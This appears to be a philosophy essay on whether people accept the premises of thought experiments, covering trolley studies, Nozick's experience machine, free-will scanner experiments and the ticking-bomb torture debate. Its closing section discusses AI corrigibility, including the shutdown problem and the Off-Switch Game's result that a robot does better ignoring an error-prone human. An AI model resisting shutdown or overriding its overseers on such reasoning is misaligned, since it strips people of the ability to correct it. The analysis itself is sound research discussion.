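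In the 2023 experiments, participants were not asked whether they believed the stated numbers. Researchers could test this more fully by stating p, varying it, and asking each participant afterward what they had taken it to be. They could also replace the man with a sack of sand of the same weight, and ask how likely the sack is to stop the trolley and whether Joe should push it. Participants who doubt that a heavy object would stop the trolley will doubt the sack too, while those who confidently say Joe should push the sack but not the man are objecting to the killing.

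### Whether stable answers are answers to the case

If people were answering cases of their own invention, we might expect their answers to vary widely, since their beliefs differ. But the philosopher Joshua Knobe reviewed a large number of studies and concluded that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups and situations. For example, early experiments had suggested that people from different cultures disagree about whether someone who is right by luck has knowledge, but later ones mostly found the same pattern of answers everywhere. The trolley cases fit his view. In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues put them to 70,000 people in 42 countries, and the switch was more popular than the push in every country.

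This is good evidence that reactions to thought experiments aren't just noise or the habits of one culture. The same person may still have conflicting reactions. Knobe's 2026 work with Ivar Hannikainen is about conflicting intuitions, and many people feel such a conflict in the footbridge case, where five deaths seem worse than one but pushing the man still seems wrong.

But answers can be consistent because everyone replaces the stated premise with the same background belief. If we asked children around the world, in a flat voice, whether Rex the barking cat barks, many would probably say no. That result would replicate well, but it would reflect what the children know about ordinary cats. People everywhere also know that trolleys are heavy and that gangsters lie, and this shared knowledge would produce the same doubts in every country and the same gap between one dilemma and another. Consistent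 answers show that people are responding to something they have in common, which could be a moral principle or a belief about trolleys.

Answers that are stable across groups can still change when the story changes. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, tested whether a known effect of the agent's role on trolley judgments appeared in a hypothetical case with the same structure but a more familiar setting. The effect reversed. Changing the case, or asking people what they believed, is more useful for finding out whether they accept what they are told than recruiting more people to answer the original.

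Most participants in the trolley experiments were members of the public, often recruited online for small payments, and they judged cases about deaths. AI researchers may not respond to scenarios about AI in the same way. Shou and colleagues think trained philosophers are better than lay people at setting their beliefs aside, and researchers who work with formal models may be too. But experts also have more beliefs to set aside. A railway engineer knows more than most people about what a trolley does to a body, and someone who debugs AI systems may find it especially hard to imagine one that never fails. An experimenter could test this by telling such people that a system never fails, asking what follows, and then asking how often they had pictured it failing.

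## The experience machine and the perfect brain scanner

Several experiments come close to that test because they describe a technology that never fails. In some, a machine gives its user any experience she wants, and in others a scanner or computer predicts every decision correctly. These are the closest tested parallel to a perfectly obedient or benevolent AI, but no participant judged such an AI, so the parallel is an inference.

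### Nozick's machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and you would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend. He asked whether you would plug in, and expected most readers to refuse.

Nozick was arguing against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. Weijers and Unger (2017), in *Deconstructive Replication*, set out the argument roughly like this:

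1. Life in the machine has more happiness than normal life.
2. If happiness were all that mattered in life, the vast majority of people would choose the machine.
3. The vast majority of reasonable people would not choose it.
4. So happiness is not all that matters.

The third step is about what people prefer, while the conclusion is about what is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* objects that although most people value wealth, someone who doesn't isn't making a mistake. It recommends a more modest version of the argument, in which the best explanation of why so many people care about reality is that contact with it is good in itself. That version fails if something else explains the refusals better.

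For decades few philosophers looked for another explanation. The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp told the New Statesman (2025) that Nozick "apparently shows that hedonism is rubbish". The philosopher Dan Weijers listed 28 authors who had stated or implied that the case was a knockdown refutation of hedonism.

Nozick tried to rule out irrelevant reasons for refusing. In the 1974 version, users come out every two years, but in a version from 1989 they stay in for life and forget they ever entered. Friendly and trustworthy aliens supply the machines, and everyone else can have one too, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. He also asked readers to ignore the distress of deciding to plug in. As in Alexander's least convenient possible world, the reader has to decide without relying on such reasons.

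### Why people turned it down

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tested how well this worked. He surveyed four classes of first-year marketing and philosophy students. Each student read one of seven scenarios and briefly explained their answer. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (about 84 percent) preferred reality to connecting to the machine.

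Weijers then sorted the reasons they wrote down. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 percent of those who refused showed imaginative resistance, meaning they rejected something the story told them. For example, they worried that the machine would malfunction or wouldn't make them happy. Another 10 percent showed what he called overactive imagination, adding frightening or exaggerated details that Nozick hadn't intended. A further 9 percent said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing", which is a fair answer to the 1974 version but has nothing to do with whether reality is valuable.

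If we discard everyone in the first two groups, about 37 of the 66 refusals remain, against 13 people who would connect. About 74 percent of the remaining students still prefer reality, or about 70 percent if we also discard those who disliked coming out every two years. Discarding the misreadings therefore shrinks the majority but doesn't eliminate it. Weijers and Unger suggested that 80 percent might be the right standard for a "vast majority" once researchers remove unsuitable answers, and by that standard the third step of Nozick's argument fails.

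Weijers and Unger expanded the sorting into nine categories, including malicious answers, answers with no reason, and answers whose reasons support the opposite choice. They judged at least 39 percent of the students' answers to Nozick's version unfit as evidence, compared with at least 23 percent for a version called "Self". They held the scenario and its readers equally responsible for imaginative resistance. Rewriting a scenario can greatly increase the share of usable answers, which rose from 51 to 83 percent in another of their cases.

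Their slides mention that one researcher's wife said he seemed to be manipulating the scenario until he got the result he wanted. Sorting the written reasons partly addresses her concern, because it can provide a reason to change the scenario other than the change's effect on the vote. But the sorting also takes judgment, and Weijers and Unger recommend that other people do it.

Some of the classifications are doubtful. The example of overactive imagination is a person who objects to having electrodes plugged into her brain, but the electrodes are part of Nozick's story. Weijers also put people who found the machine scary or unnatural in this category. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this unfair, because the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

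The encyclopedia sometimes diagnoses imaginative resistance too quickly. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw argued that to make an ordinary person believe he rivals Proust and has crowds of admirers, the machine must erase so much of his memory that he may no longer be the same person. The encyclopedia replies that Nozick's story implies that the person survives. But Belshaw's objection is that the story may be incoherent because two of its stipulations conflict, and repeating one of them doesn't answer that.

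### Starting inside the machine

People may also refuse because they prefer whatever life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) tested this by telling participants that they were already living in an experience machine and asking whether they wanted to leave.

The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results of three versions. When participants knew nothing about their real lives, 54 percent chose to return to them. When their real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 percent did, and when it was in a maximum-security prison, 13 percent did.

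Writers often compare the 13 percent with the large majority who choose reality in Nozick's version. This exaggerates the effect of starting inside the machine, because a person may value reality and still not want to go to prison. Only 24 people answered the prison version, and three of them chose to leave. The 54 percent is a better comparison. It is well below 84 percent, which suggests that starting inside makes a difference, although the two figures come from different groups of students.

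De Brigard's scenario also changes what people would give up. Someone who leaves the machine loses everyone she has ever known, even if they were simulated, and Weijers cites experiments suggesting that this may have made status quo bias look stronger than it was. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as a possible cause and discusses Second Life, a virtual world in which many users find meaning.

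### Boris and the price of reality

Weijers wanted a version that favored neither side. In his story, a stranger named Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine, where he had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences. He must now choose the machine or reality for the rest of his life, and he will forget the choice. Weijers asked participants to ignore the effects on Boris's family and to assume that the machines always work perfectly.

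*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that about 54.5 percent of 82 people thought Boris should choose the machine, compared with the 16 percent who would connect in Nozick's version. Weijers concluded that a less biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

The scenarios that produced the 16 and 54.5 percent figures differ in several ways. An earlier survey by Weijers tested the effect of one difference, the stranger's history. In that survey, 60 percent of 124 people chose the machine for a stranger who had already divided his time equally, and 48 percent of 93 did so for a stranger without that history. The history therefore seems to account for only about 12 points. Much of the remaining difference may come from choosing for somebody else, or from the greater enjoyment promised to Boris.

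Rowland objected that Weijers had made the machine life much more pleasant. Someone can believe that reality is good in itself and still think that enough extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore rewrote the story to make both lives equally happy and added that the machine would not malfunction. Of 81 people, 73 thought Boris should choose reality. Seven of the eight who chose the machine had apparently either ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine life would be safer or more pleasant, even though the story ruled out both advantages.

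The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Rowland's study is severely undermined because he didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good, which is the answer a hedonist would give. Rowland had anticipated this objection. Only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference, and people with no preference should have split about evenly between the two boxes.

*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) raises a better objection, the freebie problem. Suppose Boris is 99 percent sure that only pleasure matters. He would lose no pleasure by choosing reality, and there is a 1 percent chance that reality would give him something else of value, so he should choose it. Rowland's result can't distinguish people like Boris from people who care deeply about reality. However, most of Rowland's participants explained their choice by saying that reality matters in itself,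 which suggests that they weren't just hedging.

Rowland and Weijers may both be right about people's preferences. Most people seem to value reality when they don't have to sacrifice anything for it, and about half would give it up for a much more pleasant life. To find out how much people value reality, an experimenter could gradually increase the pleasure the machine offers while keeping everything else in Boris's story the same.

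### Whether experts do better

Philosophers sometimes reply with the expertise objection, which holds that untrained people's answers count for little because professionals have learned to set irrelevant details aside. Guido Löhr tested this in 2018 by giving several versions of the experience machine to philosophers and lay people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions than the lay people. Among those who chose reality, 46 percent of the philosophers and 39 percent of the lay people showed imaginative resistance or overactive imagination. One philosopher wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son", although in Nozick's story they can have machines too.

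Published work contains similar lapses. In 2016 the philosopher Ben Bramble argued that the machine couldn't provide the pleasures of love and friendship, because artificial intelligence was too primitive to imitate human faces, gestures and conversation. But Nozick had explicitly included the experience of loving and being loved among those the machine could provide. Bramble's claim about the technology of the time was plausible, but it didn't bear on Nozick's question.

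Löhr's results count against the suggestion by Shou and colleagues that philosophers are better at setting their beliefs aside, though experts may still have an advantage in other cases. A philosopher may also reject a stipulation deliberately and for a good reason, and a one-line survey answer doesn't show whether she did.

### Strange premises and immoral ones

Philosophers originally used "imaginative resistance" more narrowly than Weijers did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* gives the example of an alternative *Macbeth* in which Duncan's murder is unfortunate only because it disturbs Macbeth's sleep. Readers who accept witches and ghosts balk at this. Many philosophers inferred that it is especially hard to imagine moral and other value judgments being different.

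In *The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance*, Kim, Kneer and Stuart suspected that the usual examples were also very strange. They gave 845 people short stories containing either a descriptive claim or a judgment about morals, humor or beauty, and varied how extreme each claim was. In one story, the last surviving work of Picasso's greatest student is a canvas painted entirely in the yellow of the McDonald's arches. Depending on the version, the painting is somewhat beautiful or without doubt one of the most beautiful works ever made.

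Participants rated how unusual, surprising and unlike our world each claim was, and Kim and colleagues combined these ratings into a "weirdness" score. This score explained 27 percent of the variation in how hard participants found a claim to imagine. Whether the claim was a value judgment explained only another 1.9 percent.

The results were different when people judged whether the claim was true within the story. Weirdness explained 6.1 percent of the variation in their answers, and the type of claim explained another 13.2 percent. People could often imagine that the yellow canvas was beautiful, but they were less willing to accept that it was beautiful just because that was stated in the story.

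Strangeness is therefore enough to make a premise hard to imagine, even if it has no moral content. *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance* (Liao, Strohminger and Sripada, 2014) found that resistance also depends on a story's genre, so the setting may matter too. But people can easily imagine a claim and still reject it, so asking participants whether they could picture the scenario doesn't show whether they accepted it.

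### The scanner that is never wrong

A second set of experiments concerns free will. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Compatibilists think that people can act freely even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists think they can't.

In a 2014 study, Eddy Nahmias, Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter told people about neuroscientists who could predict every decision with 100 percent accuracy from earlier brain activity. Most said that a woman called Jill still voted freely after the scientists had predicted her vote. Nahmias and his colleagues took this as evidence that ordinary people are compatibilists, though they recognized that some participants might not have absorbed the premise.

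Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2015), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, checked whether they had. They distinguished intrusion from importing, in which readers only add details that a story leaves open. Importing is common. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people who agreed that God could do two things at once heard a story in which he answered two prayers. They remembered him finishing one before starting the other, although the story hadn't said this.

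In Rose and colleagues' first experiment, 94 percent of the people who read about the scanner said that Jill voted freely. The researchers then asked them three questions about whether she could have done something else. Sixty-nine percent said she could still have voted for a different candidate after the brain activity that predicted her vote, and 84 percent said she could have changed her mind once she became aware of her decision. Sixty percent answered all three questions by saying she could have done something else, even though the story stayed on the screen while they answered.

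A comparison group read that the scientists had manipulated Jill's brain to make her vote a certain way. All of them said that she did not vote freely, and only 12 percent said that she could have voted differently after the brain activity. Rose and colleagues concluded that people who saw Jill as free had read indeterminism (the view that more than one future is possible) into a story that excluded it.

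The word "could" makes some of these answers hard to interpret. A friend may correctly predict that you will order coffee every day, even though you could have ordered tea. If the prediction is perfect, Jill won't vote differently, but a compatibilist may say that she still could have if she had wanted to. Rose and colleagues partly addressed this in a later experiment, where Jill pushed a button with her left hand. Participants tended to agree that someone with exactly the same brain activity could still decide to use the right hand. Their average rating was 5.23 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.12 when scientists had manipulated Jill.

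They also asked people to imagine that the universe was recreated exactly as it had been just before Jill's choice. Sixty-nine percent put the chance that she would now use her right hand at something other than 0 or 100 percent. Rose and colleagues counted this as importing, because the story technically left open whether events would repeat.

### Half of them expected the computer to be wrong

In 2020, Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues ran a larger test with 1,296 people, reported in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*. In one story, a supercomputer that is always right uses the laws of nature and the state of the world to predict, twenty years before Jeremy is born, that he will rob a bank. In another, the universe is recreated over and over and everything happens the same way each time. Some participants read about a robot instead of Jeremy, and some read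 abstract versions that didn't describe a particular act.

Sixty-six percent of participants said the scenario was impossible. The researchers then told everyone to imagine it anyway. In a comprehension check, 93 percent correctly agreed that the story described a determined world, and the researchers excluded the rest. But 50 percent of those who read about a particular act, and 64 percent of those who read an abstract version, gave a nonzero chance that events would differ from the prediction or from the earlier run.

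These figures may be somewhat too high, because the bottom of the scale was labeled "very unlikely" rather than "impossible", and any answer above zero counted as intrusion. But participants rated robots less likely than humans to depart from what was supposed to happen. A vague scale or careless reading should have affected both sets of ratings equally, so many participants seem to have been relying on a belief about people in particular.

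*Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, a later paper by Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis, reports two preregistered studies, with predictions and methods published in advance. The researchers recruited people online and excluded those who couldn't correctly repeat the story's basic premise. The first study described Universe A, where everything, including John's decision to have French fries, is completely caused by what came before. The second used the supercomputer story. Each participant saw four statements expressing one of three mistakes about determinism.

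Of the 585 participants, 81 percent agreed with at least one of their four statements. This standard is harsh. One statement, for example, was that it isn't up to John whether he eats fries, and a philosopher who understands determinism perfectly well might agree with that. When the researchers used each person's average answer to the four statements instead, the overall failure rate was 70 percent. The rates by that measure were:

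| Mistake | Belief about a determined universe | Universe A | Supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epiphenomenalism | What people want and believe has no effect on what they do | 91% | 43% |
| Fatalism | Things will happen no matter what anyone tries to do | 90% | 67% |
| Intrusion | Someone could decide differently even if everything beforehand were the same | 57% | 71% |

Intrusion correlated strongly with saying that people in these worlds have free will (0.81 in the first study and 0.61 in the second). Disbelief in the scenario can't be the whole explanation, because 223 of the 292 people in the first study thought that Universe A was possible.

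### Whether the mistakes are what people really think

Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, argues that experimenters shouldn't try to eliminate answers that treat determinism as destroying ordinary human action, because people may really think it would. Similarly, if a survey found that some people believe abortion sends the fetus's soul to hell, we might think them badly mistaken, but the survey would have correctly recorded their belief.

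Knobe's best evidence is a comparison with computers. People say that in a determined universe a person's actions wouldn't depend on her beliefs and values, but that a computer's output would still depend on its data and code. They also think that someone in that universe could give in to a craving for ice cream but couldn't resist it. People who didn't understand "completely caused" would probably not make these distinctions. The lower figures for robots also support him.

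Other evidence fits his view less well. If people had a settled view of determinism, changing the story shouldn't change it much, but the rate of epiphenomenalism fell from 91 percent in Universe A to 43 percent with the supercomputer. In a Munich thesis, Carstensen found that people with more physicalist beliefs seemed to have a different conception of free will from those who think the mind is separate from the body. The difference came from the physicalists' tendency to take determinism to mean that thoughts have no effect. After correcting for this misunderstanding, Carstensen found no support for a real difference.

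Samuel Murray, who co-wrote the preregistered studies, raised another problem in the comments on Knobe's post. Some participants agree both that a person will do something no matter what and that there is a slight chance he won't. In the research behind *Do People Understand Determinism?* (Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer), nearly half of the participants tested for all three mistakes made all of them. Murray thinks people who haven't studied philosophy may have no concept of determinism.

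Knobe replied that people have conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do, but most don't spend decades trying to resolve them. Murray conceded that inconsistent answers alone can't show that people lack the concept. Researchers could show participants their own contradictory answers, ask which they would give up, and repeat the question a month later in different words. People should recognize the conflict and feel drawn to both answers if Knobe is right, whereas their choices should mostly follow the wording if Murray is right.

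Even if Knobe is right, the scanner experiments don't serve their original purpose when participants reject the premise. Nahmias and his colleagues wanted to know whether people would consider Jill free *if* the scanner were perfect. If someone thinks she could still defy the scanner, his response may be good evidence of what he believes about people, but it doesn't answer their question.

The same is true of the students who worried that Nozick's machine would break. Their answers are almost no evidence about whether pleasure is all that matters, but they would be useful to a company planning to sell lifelong virtual reality.

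## The ticking bomb: a case better than reality

People who doubted the trolley or the brain scanner often didn't notice they were doing so, but philosophers who write about torture have openly rejected the ticking bomb case and given their reasons. Their work is probably the most developed example in philosophy of rejecting a hypothetical based on whether it could actually happen.

In the usual version, the police have caught a man they know has hidden a bomb in a city. It will explode soon, he refuses to say where it is, and only torture will make him tell them in time. Most people who accept all this think it is morally permissible for the police to torture him.

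Earlier versions of the case assumed less. Jeff McMahan's *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy* traces it to a 1973 article by Michael Walzer, in which a political leader orders the torture of a rebel who "knows or probably knows" where some bombs are. Walzer was exploring whether leaders must sometimes do wrong. Later writers made the bomb nuclear and dropped the "probably". In 1978 the philosopher Henry Shue imagined a nuclear device in Paris, set by a fanatic who would rather die than cooperate. Shue conceded that torture would be permissible in that case, but warned that "artificial cases make bad ethics". The case had been about what is right in an emergency, but in 2002 the law professor Alan Dershowitz used it to argue that the law should allow American judges to issue torture warrants.

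### What the case adds and leaves out

Shue (2006), in *Torture in Dreamland*, argued that the case is better than reality in two ways. What he called idealization adds good features that real interrogations lack:

- The police have the right man, and they know it.
- Torture makes him disclose the truth promptly, when a real captive might hold out, lie or pass out.
- They torture one person once, and the practice doesn't spread.

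Abstraction, as he called it, removes a bad feature from the case, the institution behind the torturer. Someone who can break a fanatic within hours must have learned how, and he can only have practiced on people. A government that wants this skill available in an emergency has to train torturers and keep them employed between emergencies. The stipulation that torture works quickly therefore conflicts with the stipulation that it happens only once.

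Shue took his two terms from Onora O'Neill but used them differently. O'Neill asked whether a description asserts something false, whereas Shue asked whether it adds something good or removes something bad. Hope (2016), in *Idealization, Justice, and the Form of Practical Reason*, calls this a misreading, and also nonsensical, because we could equally say that imagining a world without slavery adds freedom or removes domination.

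Hope seems right about the terms, but Shue's argument still works in O'Neill's. In her sense, a story that doesn't mention how the torturer learned his trade is an abstraction, while one in which torture happens once and leaves nothing behind is an idealization, because it implies that the institution doesn't exist. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele similarly complains in *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”* that the reader and the terrorist seem to be alone in the world, when in reality officials in some agency would make the choice.

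Like Favara, Leif Hancox-Li doubts that O'Neill's distinction is useful. His *Idealization and Abstraction in Models of Injustice* (2017) responds to the philosopher Charles Mills, who had criticized political theories for containing idealizations. After studying formal models of injustice, Hancox-Li concluded that either the distinction depends on what a model is for, or every model in political theory contains idealizations. If so, calling the ticking bomb idealized doesn't discredit it. But the institution missing from the case clearly matters when a government is deciding whether to prepare for torture, because the government would be creating that institution.

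### Rare or virtually impossible

Shue's article supports two conclusions. The weaker is that nobody should base a general policy on exceptional cases, even if they sometimes happen. The stronger is that nobody should base institutional preparations on imaginary cases, which assumes that the ticking bomb won't happen.

The law professor Oren Gross objected to this dismissal. He opposed Dershowitz's warrants and wanted to keep an absolute legal ban on torture, so he did not dispute the weaker conclusion. But *Unhinged Frames* (Thaler, 2018) quotes him as saying that catastrophic cases are "real, albeit rare", and that it is utopian or naïve to dismiss them as artificial. Shue answered that only the high stakes are realistic. Terrorists may well threaten thousands of lives, but he thought it virtually impossible for all the other conditions to hold at once.

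Some invented numbers show how quickly a conjunction becomes unlikely. Suppose that there has to be a live bomb, the captive has to know where it is, torture has to make him talk in time, what he says has to be true, and a team has to be able to reach the bomb and disarm it. If each condition has a 50 percent chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/32,

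or about 3 percent. In 31 cases out of 32, the police would torture somebody and save nobody. Even if each condition had a 90 percent chance, all five would hold only 59 percent of the time.

In a real case, the conditions wouldn't be independent. Evidence that a man planted a bomb is also evidence that there is a bomb and that he knows where it is. If the five conditions always held or failed together, the joint probability would be 50 percent. But some conditions may make others less likely, since the fanatic most likely to have planted the bomb may also be the most likely to lie until it goes off.

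Even so, a 1 in 32 chance of saving a million people saves 31,250 on average, so someone who counts only lives would still torture the captive. The low probability of the conjunction therefore doesn't show that torture would be wrong once the police hold a suspect and fear for a city.

Shue has a better case against preparing to torture, because that decision depends on how often such an emergency arises. Suppose that one arises every 500 years and torture saves 10,000 people. Keeping torturers ready would save an average of 20 lives a year, which we would have to weigh against everyone they tortured for practice, by mistake or for lesser reasons. If torture saved a million people instead, the average would be 2,000 a year, and the answer would be much less clear. Someone counting lives can't rule out preparations just because the case is rare, so Shue's argument depends on his claim that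 it is virtually impossible.

The historical record gives him some support. In *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, McMahan (2008) knew of no actual case in which torture had averted an evil great enough to justify torturing an innocent person. He thought the stakes had never been nearly as high as in the nuclear version.

A smaller emergency came closer to meeting the other conditions. In 2002 the Frankfurt police arrested Magnus Gäfgen for kidnapping an 11-year-old boy, Jakob von Metzler, and threatened him with torture to make him reveal where Jakob was. They had the right man, and the threats made him tell the truth. But he had already killed Jakob and could reveal only the location of the body. The European Court of Human Rights later found that the threats had violated the ban on torture and inhuman treatment.

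Uwe Steinhoff, a philosopher who defends some torture, relies on this case and another German kidnapping, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On the Ethics of Torture* describes them as his strongest support. The Frankfurt case counts against the idea that only the high stakes are realistic, since police can know that they have a kidnapper and he can answer truthfully under pressure. It also shows that one unmet condition can make coercion useless without the police knowing it.

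### The question that Shue's objection doesn't answer

If the question is only whether torture is wrong in every conceivable case, the ticking-bomb case only has to be possible, as in Huemer's argument. Calling it "virtually impossible" therefore does not answer the question. Shue had in effect answered it himself in 1978, with his concession about Paris.

Fritz Allhoff makes the same point in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Why Talk about Ticking Time-Bombs?* He thinks "the real world doesn't work that way" is the wrong reply because it replaces the question with an easier one. But he accepts that anyone who uses the case has to make it relevant to real ones. They could find real circumstances that meet its conditions, or explain how a judgment about the ideal case supports one about less ideal cases.

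An opponent of all torture can also accept every stipulation and still say no. Charles Fried, in *Heaven*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, maintains an absolute ban on torture even in the example of an atomic bomb in Chicago. He acknowledges the awkward fact that in 1978 he wrote that it seemed fanatical to insist on the ban on killing the innocent when one such killing might save a whole nation.

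McMahan believes that opponents of torture damage their credibility by evading the ticking bomb case. He recommends conceding that torture would be permissible in that case, and then asking what follows for law and policy. He also objects to the argument that torture is always wrong because we can never be certain a captive is guilty. Someone who kills in self-defense may also be mistaken, but few people conclude that killing in self-defense is always wrong. He grants that the risk of error is generally much greater with torture, but considers this a difference of degree.

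McMahan thinks the case also misleads people into believing that the huge number of victims is what justifies the torture. Suppose the captive has instead ordered his men to torture one innocent person at a secret location. McMahan thinks it could still be permissible to torture the captive to find out where, even if he would suffer more than the victim. The justification, which McMahan calls liability, would be that the captive is responsible for making it unavoidable that somebody suffers, so it is fair that he should be the one.

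McMahan separates the two explanations by imagining that the bomber's small child is tortured instead, which might make the bomber talk sooner. If only the total suffering mattered, it could be right to torture the child, which seems clearly wrong to McMahan. He admits that most people would allow even torturing the child if the stakes were high enough, so the stakes matter too. But the high stakes, which Shue regarded as the realistic part of the case, may not explain why torturing the bomber seems permissible.

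One of McMahan's examples involves no interrogation. A government agent is torturing a captured rebel on an island a hundred yards offshore, using a device that causes agony at a distance without injury. The rebel's friends on the mainland need an hour to get a boat. They can do nothing, shoot the agent, or use an identical device to disable him with pain for the hour. McMahan argues that if they may kill him, they may also do something less harmful that works equally well. The example does not depend on two of Shue's idealizations, because nobody needs the agent to tell the truth and the friends know that he is guilty.

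The example depends on what counts as torture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture* says that torturers generally aim to break the victim's will, and that a woman who bites a rapist until he stops is defending herself, not torturing him. The friends want to disable the agent, so by that standard they may not be torturing him either. McMahan replies that they are deliberately causing crippling pain as a means to an end, just as the agent is, and nobody would deny that the agent is torturing his captive.

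### Which invented cases help

Albie Sachs, a South African judge whom the apartheid police had tortured, told a conference that it would be "horrific" to use any imaginary example in discussing torture, and described what had been done to him. McMahan found the description moving, but thought its force came from Sachs's innocence and the cruelty of the regime, not from its being true. To show this, he imagined the same words coming from an apartheid jailer whom people had beaten to find the keys to cells where prisoners were being tortured. Readers would probably react differently, although the suffering and its description are the same. McMahan values invented examples because no two real events would match so closely.

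Thaler accepts some invented cases and proposes tests for them. A good one must engage the audience's imagination and preserve the features of reality that matter to the real decision. He calls such cases "this-worldly" because they describe what is possible for us, here and now, unlike "other-worldly" cases, which are possible only in some remote world. A good case about torture must also let the audience see the tortured person as fragile and human. The ticking bomb engages people's imaginations, as films and television have shown, but Thaler doubts that it passes the other tests. He knew of no published hypothetical about torture that passed them all.

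These tests suit cases meant to guide action, and Thaler says political theory should guide action. He distinguishes "realist" defenders such as Dershowitz, who say that ticking bombs really occur, from "clarificationists" such as Allhoff and McMahan, who use the case to examine a principle. His tests work against the realists, since a case that misrepresents reality can't show what we should do in practice. They don't refute the clarificationists, who never said the case was realistic. Thaler replies that torture is so widespread that separating the moral question from the legal one isn't enough. That may be a reason to be careful about discussing the case in public, but it doesn't show the answer is wrong.

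### From a concession to a law

David Luban, another critic, called the ticking bomb an "intellectual fraud". He thought the story leads readers to picture a decent official facing one terrible choice, when the real choice is whether to have a practice of torture, with trained staff and no guarantee of learning anything. Once readers have agreed to torture in the story, they can only argue about how many lives justify it. Scheppele thinks the urgency of a war on terrorism then tips the balance toward torture.

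But readers who make the concession can limit it to the stated conditions. Kleinig points out in *Ticking Bombs and Torture Warrants* that the conditions can be taken in two ways, as a step toward permitting torture in other cases or as a standard too high for any actual torture to meet. Someone who agrees to torture the known bomber hasn't agreed to torture a man who might know a bomber. Luban worries that people forget the conditions, and politically he may be right, but that is a reason to repeat them.

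Several philosophers who accept torture in the hypothetical case reject it in law. Steinhoff, in *Torture*, justifies it even in some cases with far fewer lives at stake, but opposes torture warrants and any other way of institutionalizing it. McMahan wants an absolute legal ban on torturing anyone without consent. He thinks deterring governments is much more important than allowing for the rare justified case, because they have nearly always used torture on innocent people or for unjust ends.

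Gross and McMahan both consider what should happen to an official who breaks the law and really does save a city. Gross would have the official act openly, accept the legal consequences and leave the public to decide afterward whether to excuse the crime. McMahan has no firm view, but he is inclined to think that necessity should not be grounds for acquitting such a person, because wrongful torturers would hope to be acquitted too. He would allow leniency at sentencing.

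## An AI that always obeys

Writers on torture at least agree about what the ticking bomb case stipulates. People who argue about an AI that always obeys, like the hospital system in the first section, may be stipulating different things, because "obeys" has several meanings. Suppose the hospital's managers tell the system to shorten the waiting list.

- If it follows their words, it might delete the names of patients who miss a phone call.
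- If it follows their intention, it works out that they want people treated sooner and schedules more operations.
- If it accepts correction, it may misunderstand the order, but it stops when they tell it to and doesn't try to keep them from telling it.

Obeying people can conflict with serving their interests. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who turns on manual driving by accident.

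Researchers call an AI's willingness to accept correction corrigibility. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes the aim as an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

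Whether an AI that always obeys could ever seize power depends on what "obeys" means. An AI that follows the literal wording of its orders might seize power because that was the quickest way to carry out a careless order. One that follows its commander's intentions would seize power if the commander wanted it to. One that accepts correction might begin to seize power, and whether it succeeded would depend on whether somebody with the authority to stop it noticed in time. The claim "It never would obey" is just as ambiguous, since a system might understand its users' intentions well and still resist being switched off.

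### Why a machine might let people switch it off

An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterward. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what would give a machine a reason to let itself be switched off. It tries to derive obedience from other assumptions instead of stipulating it.

In their game, a robot is considering an action that could be good or bad for a person. It wants whatever is best for her, but only she knows whether the action is good. The robot can act without her permission, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and let her decide. Suppose it thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The average results are:

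- Acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Letting her decide, if she never makes a mistake: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot's best choice is to defer to the human, because she stops the action exactly when it would harm her. The robot doesn't value obedience for its own sake.

Now suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

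0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This falls to 2, the value of acting without her, when e is 0.4. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better by ignoring her.

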